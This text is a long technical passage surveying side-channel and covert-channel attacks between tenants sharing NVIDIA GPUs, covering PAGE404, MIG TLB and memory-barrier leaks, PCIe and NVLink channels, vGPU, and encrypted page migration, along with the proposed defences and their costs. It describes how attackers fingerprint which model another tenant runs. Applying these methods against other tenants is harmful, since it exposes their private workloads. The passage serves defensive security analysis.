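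MIG does not divide this table among its partitions. In a test, a process in one MIG instance read a page 254 times, two accesses short of the threshold. A process in a second instance then read several hundred other pages, after which the first process made the last two accesses. If the page still had its counter, it moved. Once the second process had read about 360 to 380 pages, the first process's page mostly stayed where it was. The result was the same without MIG. An operator could run this test on a newer chip to find out whether its partitions have their own counters.

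The sharing leaks information because the first process in the test could tell whether another tenant had been reading CPU memory by checking whether its own page had moved. A spy who repeats this for all eight sets gets a coarse record of when the victim was active and which sets its data fell into. Such records were enough to tell ten small CUDA programs apart with about 94.5% accuracy.

That experiment required changing the victim programs to allocate memory with malloc. A victim whose data sits entirely in cudaMalloc memory does not use the counters, so preloading a model closes this leak once loading has finished.

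### The shared driver

Preloading does not close PAGE404's other leak, because there the pages that move belong to the spy. The spy reads one of its own pages until the counter reaches the threshold, then measures how long the driver takes to start moving it. The driver handles each notification in four stages:

1. A short routine turns off the interrupt and schedules the rest of the work.
2. A longer routine reads the waiting notifications in batches. It uses the same work queue as the page-fault handler, so it has to wait if the driver is already handling another tenant's faults.
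3. The driver works out which program each address belongs to, chooses a destination and instructs a copy engine to move the page. This stage needs locks that the driver may also hold while it allocates or frees memory for someone else.
4. The driver clears the counters and turns the interrupt back on.

The stages run one after another, so a delay in any of them adds to the total. The researchers measured this total in memory accesses instead of seconds. On an otherwise idle machine, the spy could make 20 to 30 more accesses before the page moved. The number rises when the victim starts a process, allocates memory, launches kernels or shuts down, even if the victim does not use unified memory. Encrypting migrated pages, which Yang and Jog say confidential computing does, would not help because the spy times its own pages and does not need to read the victim's.

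The same delays revealed what a tenant was running even when it used only the CPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this to mmap_lock, a Linux lock that protects a process's memory map. The driver has to read that map before it moves a page, and must wait while another thread is changing the map. But Linux gives each process its own mmap_lock, so a victim in one container should not directly delay a spy in another. The cause of the measured leak may therefore lie elsewhere in the kernel. If so, giving each tenant a separate driver queue could leave the leak open.

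### What PAGE404 recovered

Nazaraliyev and colleagues first measured both leaks as covert channels between two MIG instances. The counter channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, which gives a capacity of roughly 7,500 bits per second after correction for errors. Using two sets of counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors, and the corrected capacity to roughly 11,100. The driver channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, for a corrected capacity of roughly 6,100. However, it worked in only about half of all runs because the sender could not control how busy the driver was, so its capacity averaged over all runs is closer to 3,000 bits per second.

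The less reliable channel produced most of the results against real victims. Each score below is the best F1 score among several classifiers trained and tested on the same machine.

| Victim's workload | Leak | Items on the list | Blind guess | F1 score | Length of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Driver delay | 20 | 5% | 93.7% | 48 s |
| CUDA sample programs | Driver delay | 25 | 4% | 93.6% | 8 s |
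| CPU benchmarks | Driver delay | 25 | 4% | 89.0% | 45 s |
| CUDA programs using malloc | Shared counters | 10 | 10% | 94.5% | 50 s |

The language-model result demonstrates fingerprinting, not extraction, so a tenant with a private architecture loses much less than one running a public model. The driver delay is also a poor starting point for extraction because it reflects the driver's workload and does not directly measure a layer's size.

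The gap between the 94% and the 72% from the test across providers gives only a rough idea of how much protection an unfamiliar machine offers, because the two tests used different features and classifiers. A blind guess would be right 5% of the time, so the attacker kept about 75% of the original advantage over guessing. The task was also easier than the one an attacker would face in a large cloud, because the list had only 20 models, none with more than about 3 billion parameters, and the traces included start-up. A server that had been running for days would show neither the start-up nor the shutdown pattern, and PAGE404 doesn't report a separate score for that case.

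The spy also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The victim, Google's Gemma 3 1B, ran slowly, at about 0.3 seconds per token, so this error corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. On a server that produces 100 tokens per second, the same timing error would be about 150 tokens.

### NVIDIA's response

The researchers reported PAGE404 to NVIDIA before publication. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

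On the first point, NVIDIA is right that nobody has recovered a layer list this way. But even a "coarse-grained" leak is a concern for a tenant running a public model, who needs to hide which model it is.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues dispute the second point, arguing that the attack does not need the tenants to share a physical NVLink connection and that tenants on separate Grace Hopper modules in one machine could still delay each other through the driver. They stopped timing when the data transfer began and found that software causes most of the delay, which supports the first claim. The second is still a prediction, because the published experiments put both tenants on a single module.

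If NVIDIA assumes that tenants who distrust each other will not share a Grace Hopper module, then operators can use MIG on that module to divide capacity but cannot rely on it as a security boundary. Giving each tenant a whole module removes the shared counters, but it ties up a full GPU for a job that may need a seventh of one. MIG also leaks outside unified memory. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) bypassed it through other shared parts of the GPU in *Veiled Pathways*, and Gu, Levine and colleagues attacked its cache partitioning in *Behind Bars*.

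### Dividing or clearing the counters

Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose two kinds of fix, separate counters and a separate driver path for each partition, and test neither.

Reserving counters for each MIG partition would stop one tenant from evicting another's counters. It would require new hardware, and with seven partitions each tenant would have only about 36 counters, enough to track about 73 MB instead of 512 MB. A program that spreads its accesses more widely would often lose a count before it reached 256, so fewer of its busy pages would move to the GPU. A spy would also switch to measuring the driver delay, the leak used to identify the language models.

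PAGE404's covert channel uses 512 MB pages to find counters in the same set. Denying tenants these pages would make the attack harder to carry out but probably not stop it, because reading about 400 ordinary pages was enough to flush most of the table.

Clearing the counters between tenants is a more modest measure. The researchers do not list it among their fixes, but it follows from one of their findings. Counts are tied to physical addresses and persist after a process ends, and the driver resets them only when a program starts on an idle GPU. In one test, a separate program kept the GPU open while one process read a page 128 times and exited, and a second process then read the same physical page another 128 times. The page moved, which showed that the count had carried over from the first process to the second.

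The driver already has a command that clears the whole counter table, so running it whenever a tenant leaves should be a small change. However, this would also erase the remaining tenants' counts and delay their migrations. A spy who kept a page just below the migration threshold could notice the reset and learn that someone had left. Clearing only the departing tenant's counters would avoid both problems. Neither approach helps while two tenants run at the same time.

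Nazaraliyev and colleagues also describe a possible finer-grained attack. If the spy and the victim have pages in the same 2 MB region, they share a counter, and the spy could estimate the victim's number of accesses to within 5%. Giving each tenant CPU memory in whole, aligned 2 MB blocks should prevent this, although the tenants would still compete for counters.

### Separating the driver or switching migration off

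To close the driver leak, NVIDIA would have to give each partition its own queue and locks, or otherwise guarantee that one tenant's requests cannot delay another's. It could do this in a software update. The hard part is finding every point of contention, because requests in separate queues can still wait for the same copy engine or kernel lock. One such point is enough for a spy who retrains on the new delays.

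Until then, an operator can try to prevent the migrations that the spy times. The 2024 copy of the driver source hosted by DragonFly BSD has a setting that turns migration by access counters on or off, though the operator would need to check that the installed driver still has it. With the setting off, busy pages stay in CPU memory, and the GPU reads them over the slower link. But cudaMallocManaged memory normally migrates on page faults, and the handler for those faults uses the same queue. A spy could time page faults instead, so the operator would have to block both kinds of migration for every tenant, even if the victim doesn't use unified memory.

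Grace Hopper also has two memory modes, NUMA and CDMM, that could affect the attack. According to NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)*, in NUMA mode Linux treats GPU memory as part of the system's memory, and the kernel can move data there automatically. Nazaraliyev and colleagues do not compare the two modes, so the value of CDMM mode as a defence is unknown.

Limits on a tenant's memory would slow the spy down. Each measurement uses up a page, because a page that has moved to the GPU cannot trigger the same migration again. The spy also skips every second 64 KB page to avoid triggering the prefetcher, so each sample takes up 128 KB. The longest traces had 737,000 samples and needed about 90 GB of CPU memory, while the language-model traces had 120,000 samples and needed about 15 GB. A limit below that would force the spy to pause and move its pages back, which would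 leave gaps in the trace but not end the attack.

The spy is conspicuous because it moves thousands of pages per second and hardly uses them afterwards. Earlier detectors for GPU attacks relied on performance counters, which MIG separates by instance, so they would probably miss a spy in another partition. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all instances from the host. An adaptive spy would then sample less often, and the language-model attack already worked at about 2,500 samples per second, well below the researchers' top speed of 17,000. A detector would have to recognise the slower rate without flagging ordinary programs that migrate many pages.

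### vGPU and MIGraine

vGPU looks like a ready-made way to separate the driver, since each virtual machine has its own. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* adds that such a vGPU has exclusive access to the resources of its MIG instance. Nazaraliyev and colleagues consider vGPU for this purpose and raise two problems. NVIDIA does not support it on Arm platforms, which rules out Grace Hopper. And the guest drivers still go through one vGPU manager on the host, so the delays may simply move there.

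*MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, suggests that the second problem is real. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, it demonstrates leakage through page-fault contention between MIG instances, even when they belong to separate vGPUs. Separate guest drivers were evidently not enough to prevent this leakage. The contention could be in the host's manager or in the GPU's fault-handling hardware, and each would need a different fix.

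This can be consistent with NVIDIA's *Unified Virtual Memory (UVM)*, which says that unified memory is disabled by default under vGPU. A victim without unified memory would have no page migrations to expose, but an operator can enable it for a Linux virtual machine whose vGPU holds either a whole physical GPU or a whole MIG instance. Separate vGPUs on separate MIG instances can meet that condition. Nazaraliyev and colleagues do not say which setting *MIGraine* used, so the attack may have needed unified memory switched on or caused faults in some other way.

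Leaving unified memory off, the default, is still the better choice for tenants who distrust each other. It also lets the operator move a running virtual machine to another host, a feature NVIDIA disables when unified memory is on. However, tenants then cannot allocate more memory than their vGPU has, and some models served through NIM, NVIDIA's packaged inference service, will run on vLLM instead of NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM engine.

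The setting applies to one virtual machine at a time, and refusing unified memory only to the sensitive one may not protect it. In PAGE404, victims that did not use unified memory still delayed the spy's migrations, and the same could happen with page faults under vGPU. The operator should therefore refuse unified memory to every virtual machine on the GPU. A vGPU that gets only a time-sliced fraction of a GPU cannot use unified memory, so it avoids the page-migration channel, but the tenants sharing that GPU still take turns using the same caches.

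## Partitioning the other shared parts of the GPU

Turning unified memory off for every tenant stops page migrations, but tenants on one GPU may still share caches, TLBs and links. MIG is NVIDIA's main way of separating these parts. NVIDIA promises each instance "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" in its documentation, but researchers have found several places where instances still affect one another.

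### What MIG divides

Gu and colleagues tested whether MIG divides the L2 cache on an H100. They filled one instance's cache, ran a range of memory operations and driver calls in another instance, and checked whether any data was missing from the first.

Almost nothing in the second instance evicted the first instance's data. However, the L2 cache emptied in every instance when any program on the GPU ended and destroyed its context (the GPU's equivalent of a process). A spy can learn from this that a program has ended, but little about its network's layers. Otherwise, MIG stops the standard cache attack, in which a spy fills part of the cache and waits for the victim to push the spy's data out.

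NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with its Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and A30. It released a second version in 2022 with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

| Part of the GPU | Separate for each MIG instance? |
|---|---|
| SMs and L1 caches | Yes |
| L2 cache storage | Yes |
| GPU memory and its controllers | Yes |
| Copy engines and media engines | Yes |
| Last-level TLB | No on Ampere; NVIDIA reports a fix on Hopper |
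| Effects of memory barriers | No on Ampere or Hopper |
| Access counters for page migration | No on Grace Hopper |
| PCIe link to the CPU | No |

### The last-level TLB

The first known attack on MIG used the TLB. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found three levels of TLB on Ampere GPUs. The first serves a pair of SMs, and the second serves a larger group that always belongs to a single instance. The third serves the whole GPU, and MIG does not divide it. A memory access takes less than 850 cycles if the TLBs hold its translation and usually more than 1,250 if they do not, so one tenant can tell when another has evicted its entries.

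The researchers tried this on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out MIG instances. They sent data between two tenants of one A100 at 31 kilobits per second with about 0.2% errors. The rate fell to 25 kilobits per second when the sender's instance was also training a neural network.

A real victim leaks much less than a cooperating sender. The second-level TLB can cover 64 GB of memory, and no instance has more than 40 GB on the GPUs in the study, so an ordinary program rarely needs the third level once it has warmed up. A spy therefore learns mostly about start-up. From this phase, Zhang and colleagues identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a victim was using, with 100% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they changed the victim's model and dataset without retraining the classifier. The trace therefore seems to depend more on the framework than on the network's layers.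 (Gu and colleagues describe this study as fingerprinting image models, but its published results are for frameworks.)

Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA white paper for the claim that Hopper mitigates it, but they report no test of their own.

Dividing the TLB should barely slow access to ordinary data. The A100's third-level TLB has 4,096 entries. With the usual 2 MB pages, each entry covers up to 32 MB, so the whole TLB covers up to 128 GB. A seventh of that is about 18 GB, more than the 10 GB of memory in the smallest instance of an 80 GB GPU. But unified memory can use 64 KB pages, and each entry then covers only 1 MB. A seventh of the TLB would cover about 585 MB, so programs with large data sets would have to read the page table more often.

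For GPUs already in use, Zhang and colleagues built a software defence that runs in a spare MIG instance. It monitors the third-level TLB and, if it detects an unusual number of misses, floods the small buffers that hold recently evicted entries. The prototype disrupted the covert channel, and another tenant's training run took about 79 minutes with or without it. However, the defence uses extra power and occupies an instance the operator could otherwise rent out. The researchers do not report testing it against a spy who slows down to stay below the detection threshold.

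### TLBs under time slicing

When virtual machines take turns on a GPU, they cannot compete for its parts at the same time. But TLB entries can remain after a turn ends. A spy can fill the TLB, wait for the victim's turn, and then check which entries have disappeared.

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A10 shared through vGPU. With 91% accuracy, the attack identified which of 100 websites a user in another virtual machine was visiting. It also detected hidden opponents in a video game.

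They did not test neural networks. Individual layers would probably be hard to separate this way, because a turn lasts milliseconds and a single TLB entry can cover 32 MB, enough for several layers. Fingerprinting a model is more plausible, since it resembles the website attack.

The limit on each tenant's memory does not prevent the attack. With 2 MB pages, a spy would need 64 GB to be able to fill any chosen part of the A10's last-level TLB, and a virtual machine typically gets 4 to 12 GB. But Jin and colleagues found that memory allocated through Vulkan, a graphics interface, comes in 64 KB pages, and that CUDA programs can then use it. By the same arithmetic, the spy would then need only about 2 GB. They also found that programs under vGPU keep the same virtual addresses from run to run, even with address randomisation turned on, which makes a victim's traces more repeatable.

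The researchers suggest two hardware remedies from earlier work on secure TLBs. A static-partition TLB sets aside entries for each tenant, so tenants cannot evict one another's entries. A random-fill TLB weakens the connection between the address a program uses and the entry that changes. A spy might still be able to count the changed entries, which could help with fingerprinting. Neither design can be added to an existing GPU.

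NVIDIA could instead change the vGPU software to flush the TLB at the end of every turn. Jin and colleagues expect this to be too slow for production use, because each program would have to rebuild its entries every time, but they give no measurements.

Rebuilding the entries after a flush could use up much of a turn lasting a few milliseconds, so the delay is worth measuring. As a rough estimate, a virtual machine with 12 GB has 6,144 pages of 2 MB. If each page caused one miss that added 400 cycles, and the GPU handled the misses one at a time, rebuilding the entries would take about 2.5 million cycles, or 1.6 milliseconds at 1.5 GHz. The real delay could be much lower, because a GPU can overlap many misses and a program may not touch all its memory in one turn. A flush would also have to cover the data caches, which can carry traces of one tenant's activity into the next turn.

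Tenants can add noise themselves by reading random addresses spread across the TLB during sensitive work. Jin and colleagues did not test this either. A spy who collects many traces may be able to average the noise away. NVIDIA decided that the attack was not a bug but said newer GPU architectures would have better TLB isolation.

### The memory-barrier leak

A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. Gu and colleagues found that barriers in one MIG instance affect the L2 cache in all the others. They ran a program that only counted and used NVIDIA's profiler to record its cache requests. The profiler recorded about 2,000 requests when the neighbouring instance was idle and 43,000 when it was repeatedly launching kernels. Nearly all the additional requests were barriers.

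The neighbour's program contained no barrier instructions. The researchers conclude that the driver issues them during kernel launches, some memory calls, and the creation or destruction of contexts. Launches matter most for a neural network because they are so frequent. One inference with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, involved about 19,000 kernel launches but only 905 memory copies.

A spy can detect these barriers without the profiler by running many loads in parallel and timing them. Kernel launches in one instance slowed a certain type of load in another by only 0.7%, but the delay was consistent enough to detect this way. The size of the delay depends on how often the victim launches kernels, not on how many threads each kernel has. The spy therefore records the timing of the launches, which reflects how long each operation takes.

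To see whether this rhythm identifies a model, Gu and colleagues recorded 300 traces of each of 20 language models, using varied prompts. Each trace lasted three seconds, with a sample every 0.2 milliseconds. A neural network trained on the traces achieved an F1 score of 94.28%, compared with 5% accuracy for random guessing. The spy could also count the tokens in GPT-Neo's answers, with 97.4% accuracy for answers of 30 to 100 tokens.

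Unlike the TLB attack, this one works while the victim is serving requests with a model that fits entirely in GPU memory. It is therefore a greater threat to a running model, even though its covert channel carries only 1.57 kilobits per second, about a twentieth of the TLB channel's rate.

The attack still only fingerprints models, and it would be hard to extend to extraction. If GPT-Neo's 19,000 launches fit into a three-second trace, each sample covers more than one launch on average, so neighbouring kernels blur together. The tests also used the same GPU for training and testing, and assumed that the victim used a fixed batch size, such as one request at a time. A spy that trained on a different machine might do worse, as happened with PAGE404.

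Upgrading from Ampere to Hopper replaces one leak with another. On the Ampere A100 and A30, barriers still cross between instances, but kernel launches do not trigger them. The covert channel works on those GPUs, but the attack on language models does not. A program that often copies memory might still be exposed. The H200, another Hopper GPU, behaved like the H100, and changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference.

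NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. NVIDIA gave no details of any plan to fix Hopper. The researchers could not test MIG together with confidential computing, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for that combination.

### Noise and countermeasures

Other tenants make the spy's job harder, because the spy cannot tell whose barriers caused a delay. Gu and colleagues measured the covert channel's capacity with one or two neighbours launching kernels at different rates:

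| Neighbours' launch rate | One neighbour | Two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per second | 1.30 kbps | 0.93 kbps |
| 2,000 per second | 1.05 kbps | 0.87 kbps |
| 3,000 per second | 0.97 kbps | 0.77 kbps |

With two neighbours at the highest rate, the channel kept about half its original capacity, which would be ample for identifying one of 20 models. But the test does not show how well the attack works on a crowded GPU, because the researchers do not report fingerprinting accuracy with the neighbours present. GPT-Neo also seems to launch more than 6,000 kernels per second, twice the highest rate in the test, so a neighbour running a similar model could create more noise than any in the table.

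A victim could create such noise deliberately by renting a second MIG instance and issuing barriers from it at random times, as Gu and colleagues suggest. This roughly doubles the cost for a tenant who needs only one instance. It may also slow the neighbours, since a program issuing barriers continuously slowed ordinary loads in another instance by up to 3.2%. The victim could avoid renting a second instance by putting the extra barriers in the model's own code, but barriers slow memory operations much more within the instance that issues them.

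They also suggest merging the model's operations into fewer, longer kernels. The spy's signal weakens as launches become less frequent, and merging kernels can also make a program faster. But merging them takes a lot of engineering work, particularly when the model relies on closed libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which use many short kernels. A spy who retrains on the merged version could still learn from the total running time and the remaining launches.

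Gu and colleagues tested neither countermeasure. The results with noisy neighbours suggest that random barriers at a modest rate would leave much of the signal intact. Issuing barriers continuously might hide more, because the profiler's barrier count stopped rising once the program issuing them had about 512 threads. If the hardware is already at that limit, the victim's barriers may add little that a spy can detect.

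### Memory clocks, media engines and PCIe

*Veiled Pathways* examined parts of the GPU outside the SMs and caches, including the memory clock, which speeds up when a kernel runs and slows down some time after it finishes. On a desktop GPU shared through MPS, two programs used the clock to communicate at 0.5 bits per second. At that rate, a spy could learn when the GPU is busy but hardly anything about individual layers. Fixing the clock speed would close the channel but use more energy, and giving each partition its own clock would take a lot of chip area.

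The media engines, which compress and decompress video and images, can reveal more about the network. When a victim trains an image classifier, the JPEG engine decodes each batch of pictures before the network processes it. A deeper network spends longer on each batch, so the engine is less busy. The engine's average utilisation on an A100 differed visibly between AlexNet and three sizes of ResNet. This leak also requires MPS, since MIG gives each instance its own engines. The proposed remedy for MPS is to reserve part of each engine for each process, but then a busy process could not use capacity that others leave idle.

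PCIe was the only component in the study that leaked between MIG instances. On an A100 divided into seven instances, the time to copy data into one instance grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once. A covert channel using this effect ran at 6.8 kilobits per second with a 3.3% error rate, which gives a capacity of about 5.4 kilobits per second after accounting for errors.

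The researchers also identified which of 12 language models was running in another instance, with 93.75% accuracy. The victims kept some of their weights in CPU memory and copied them across the link during inference. Keeping all the weights in GPU memory mostly avoids this leak.

An operator who cannot rely on tenants to do that would need fixed shares of PCIe bandwidth, which *Veiled Pathways* proposes but does not test. Fixed shares would slow transfers whenever the link is otherwise idle. Loading 7 GB over a 50 GB/s link takes 0.14 seconds at full speed but nearly a full second with a seventh of the bandwidth. Blocking the traffic counter used in the language-model attack would slow transfers less, but a spy could still time copies directly, as in the covert channel.

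### Links between GPUs

Tenants with separate GPUs can still share the NVLink connections between them. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari et al., 2023) showed that a program on one GPU can monitor the L2 cache of another. A GPU caches data from its own memory even when another GPU requests it. The spy program therefore reserves memory on the victim's GPU, reads it over NVLink, and detects when the victim's program evicts it from the cache.

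In a test on NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs, the spy used the number of cache misses to infer the size of a hidden layer in a small neural network, distinguishing, for example, 128 neurons from 512. This attack came closer to extracting an architecture than the MIG attacks did, although it recovered only one property of a simple model.

MIG would not have helped, because it does not separate requests arriving from other GPUs, and at the time NVIDIA did not support it for programs spanning several GPUs. Dutta and colleagues rejected restricting access to other GPUs' memory because most multi-GPU programs depend on it. That objection applies to GPUs working on the same job. Tenants who distrust each other don't need to share memory, so the operator can give each tenant access only to its own GPUs. This should stop the attack, which requires the spy to reserve memory on the victim's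 GPU.

*NVBleed* measured traffic on the links themselves, using P100 and V100 GPUs. When the spy and victim used different GPUs in the same virtual machine, the spy could identify the victim's application among 18 from timing alone, with an F1 score of up to 97%. On servers where the victim used eight GPUs, the best scores were 82% and 73%.

Separate virtual machines prevented the spy from slowing the victim's transfers, but the spy's counters still reflected traffic between two GPUs in the other machine, even though the two machines were not communicating. From these counters, the spy could recognise which of 50 3D characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 89%. The researchers created both virtual machines inside a single rented Google Cloud instance, so they did not show that Google would place two separate customers this way.

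Limiting how often the counters can be read is a weak defence. At one reading per second, the F1 score for the 3D characters was still above 40%, compared with 2% for a blind guess. Blocking the counters should stop the attack between virtual machines, but the host has to enforce the block because a tenant may be able to install an older driver without it. Inside one virtual machine, timing alone still gave an F1 score above 83%.

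### Giving each tenant a whole GPU

A tenant with a whole GPU doesn't share its TLB, caches or access counters, but other tenants can't use any capacity it leaves idle. Suppose, for illustration, that 42 tenants each need a tenth of a GPU on average, each tenant's model fits in a seventh of a GPU's memory, and a GPU costs $3 per hour. Utilisation here counts only the tenants' useful work.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Average utilisation | Average cost per tenant-hour |
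|---|---|---|---|
| One MIG instance per tenant | 6 | 70% | $0.43 |
| The same, with one instance per GPU reserved for monitoring the TLB | 7 | 60% | $0.50 |
| Two instances per tenant, one of them for extra barriers | 12 | 35% | $0.86 |
| Whole GPUs for seven sensitive tenants, MIG for the other 35 | 12 | 35% | $0.86 |
| A whole GPU for every tenant | 42 | 10% | $3.00 |

Giving every tenant a whole GPU costs seven times as much as using MIG. But if only seven of the 42 tenants have an architecture worth hiding, giving whole GPUs to those seven costs the same in total as renting a second instance for all 42. Whole GPUs are also the better use of the money, because those seven then share no cache or TLB with other tenants, while the extra barriers are an untested way of obscuring one leak.

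Some tenants can avoid most of the extra cost. A model that needs most of a GPU's memory would occupy the whole GPU anyway. An organisation with several small models can put them on the same GPU, where they can observe only one another. A tenant with batch work could rent a whole GPU for 2.4 hours a day, which at these prices costs $7.20, compared with $10.29 for keeping a MIG instance all day. This works only if the job can use the whole GPU efficiently and wait its turn. The operator must also clear the GPU between tenants.

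Giving each tenant a whole GPU does not isolate everything. Tenants in the same server can still share PCIe, the CPU's memory controllers and possibly the driver, and a bus probe or privileged host can observe as much as before. NVIDIA said in response to PAGE404 that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, but an operator who rents out single GPUs from a linked server should check this. If tenants do share it, the operator can disable the links between them or rent out each linked group as a unit. Renting an eight-GPU server as a unit would cost $24 per hour at the prices above, which makes sense only for a tenant whose work needs several GPUs.

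## Encrypting migrated pages

Giving one tenant a whole GPU does not stop a bus probe or a privileged host from observing page transfers. NVIDIA's confidential computing keeps both from reading the weights, but UMProbe needs only the timing and size of those transfers, and encrypting a page does not change its size.

### How encryption changes a migration

A confidential virtual machine keeps its data in private memory, which neither the host nor the GPU can read. Data for the GPU therefore passes through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that both can read. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and Yang and Jog traced this path on H100 GPUs by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers. A page fault now takes these steps:

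1. The GPU records the fault in its own protected memory. A control processor on the GPU encrypts the record, copies it to a buffer in ordinary memory and notifies the driver.
2. The driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, decrypts the record and chooses the pages to move.
3. The driver encrypts each 4 KB page on the CPU and puts the result in the bounce buffer. It also encrypts the commands that tell the GPU what to do with the pages.
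4. A copy engine fetches each page, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and stores it in GPU memory as plain data. The replay then follows as usual.

AES-GCM encrypts each page with a secret key and a number called an initialization vector (IV), which must never repeat under the same key. If the IV stayed the same, a page would look identical each time it crossed the link, and a spy could recognise a layer's weights whenever they returned after an eviction.

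The CPU and GPU each keep a count of messages and use it to set the initialization vector. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the receiver decrypts with its own count rather than one sent with the data. If an attacker records a message and resends it, decryption fails because the receiver's count has changed.

Because the counts must match, the driver also has to encrypt pages in the order the GPU accesses them. Suppose the driver encrypts page B in advance as message 8, but the GPU needs page A first. Page A then becomes message 8, and the driver has to encrypt page B again. To avoid this, the current driver waits for a fault before encrypting a page, and the GPU threads that need the page wait too.

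### The cost on real hardware

Yang and Jog measured this path on a server with an Intel Xeon CPU and an H100. The driver encrypted pages at about 1.3 GB/s, using a single thread and the Linux kernel's encryption software. At that speed, the 4,608 KB layer from the earlier examples takes:

4,718,592 bytes ÷ 1,300,000,000 bytes per second = 0.0036 seconds, or 3.6 ms

Their figure of 2.98 microseconds per page gives 3.4 ms for the layer's 1,152 pages, probably because they count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. Three of the layer sizes from earlier compare as follows, assuming a 50 GB/s link:

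| Size of weights | Pages | Time to encrypt | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 KB | 72 | 0.23 ms | 0.006 ms |
| 1,152 KB | 288 | 0.91 ms | 0.024 ms |
| 4,608 KB | 1,152 | 3.63 ms | 0.094 ms |

Encrypting migrated pages takes about 38 times as long as transferring them. Encryption speed was consistent across applications, so the delay grows predictably with the size of the layer. This could make a layer's size easier to infer from timing than without encryption, though nobody has tested this with an attack.

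The share of fault-batch handling time that the driver spends on encryption depends on the workload and the prefetch setting. With aggressive prefetching, encryption took more than 70% of that time in a convolutional network and 44% in a matrix multiplication. The most cautious setting lowered the share for the matrix multiplication to 16%, but caused nearly nine times as many batches.

For the convolutional network, cautious prefetching was clearly more efficient. It encrypted 96.8% less data than aggressive prefetching and needed only 8.3% more batches. However, much of the data moved by aggressive prefetching was presumably not needed at that moment, which would blur the sizes of the network's layers, so cautious prefetching may also leak more.

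An owner can avoid most of this overhead by not using unified memory. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that kernels without unified memory ran at almost the same speed in confidential mode, although launching them took longer. Kernels with it slowed drastically. The worst case in their slides was about 164,000 times, presumably for a very short kernel that spent nearly all its time waiting for pages.

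Explicit copies are faster because they use a different encryption library. They ran at about 3 GB/s in Yang and Jog's tests, and a newer version of the library raised peak encryption speed to 8.6 GB/s. For a model with 14 GB of weights, encryption would take about 11 seconds through unified memory, 4.6 seconds through explicit copies with the older library, and as little as 1.6 seconds with the newer one. In confidential mode, preloading the weights with one explicit copy is therefore also faster than migrating them through unified memory.

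### Encrypting pages early

Yang and Jog also found that the driver thread was asleep 87% of the time on average, waiting for more faults from the GPU. Their redesign, LÆGIS, uses this time to encrypt pages before the GPU requests them.

To make this possible, LÆGIS gives each 2 MB block of memory its own IV instead of deriving the IV from the order of messages. Each IV consists of a 19-bit identifier and a 77-bit value that starts at random and increases as the block is reused. The CPU and GPU both keep a table of these IVs, which takes 8 MB in each stack of GPU memory. The driver can then encrypt blocks in any order. It starts with pages whose faults are already waiting in the buffer, then moves on to other pages in CPU memory.

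Yang and Jog tested LÆGIS in a simulator, using encryption speeds and idle times from the real server. These are the average speeds across 16 workloads, relative to the current encrypted design with default prefetching:

| Simulated design | Default prefetching | Aggressive prefetching |
|---|---|---|
| Current encrypted paging | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| LÆGIS | 2.22 | 2.74 |
| Paging with no encryption cost | 2.36 | 4.60 |

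LÆGIS removes nearly all of the encryption overhead with default prefetching, but much overhead remains with aggressive prefetching because there is more data to encrypt than the idle time allows. The 2.74× speedup also includes the benefit of the prefetching itself. Compared with current encryption under the same prefetching, the speedup is about 2.25×.

Faster encryption alone helped much less. A simulated hardware encryption engine on the CPU made the current design 1.19 times as fast with default prefetching. Using four threads made it 35% slower because each batch was too small to divide efficiently. LÆGIS would need changes to the GPU's copy engines and page tables, so an operator cannot add it to an existing H100.

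LÆGIS improves performance and excludes side channels from its threat model. The GPU still receives its pages over the same link. Yang and Jog acknowledge that an observer may see the link active for a shorter time during each fault batch. They also point out that an earlier system, PipeLLM, can introduce its own timing leak. It predicts which data the GPU will need next, and when a prediction is wrong, it may send empty operations, visible to an observer, to make the two counts match again. A faster encryption scheme may change the trace, so anyone who adopts one should repeat the leak tests.

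### What remains visible

Encryption hides the weights, the fault addresses and most commands. Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined each path between the CPU and GPU and found several signals that it leaves exposed to the host:

| Data | Protection | What the host can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Migrated pages | Encrypted | When the transfers happen and how large they are |
| Page-fault records | Encrypted | A pointer that advances with every fault |
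| Messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, headers in plain text | The order and length of messages |
| Commands to move pages | Encrypted | Some of the signals used to set up the secure channels |
| Commands to erase freed memory | Signed but not encrypted | The commands themselves |
| Kernel code and launch settings | Probably encrypted, but the software is closed source | Unknown |

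The entry on transfer times and sizes is inferred from how the bounce buffer works, not from the paper's experiments. In those experiments, transfers of 4,096 bytes through the control processor took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes. These are the driver's own management transfers, so they reveal little about layers directly.

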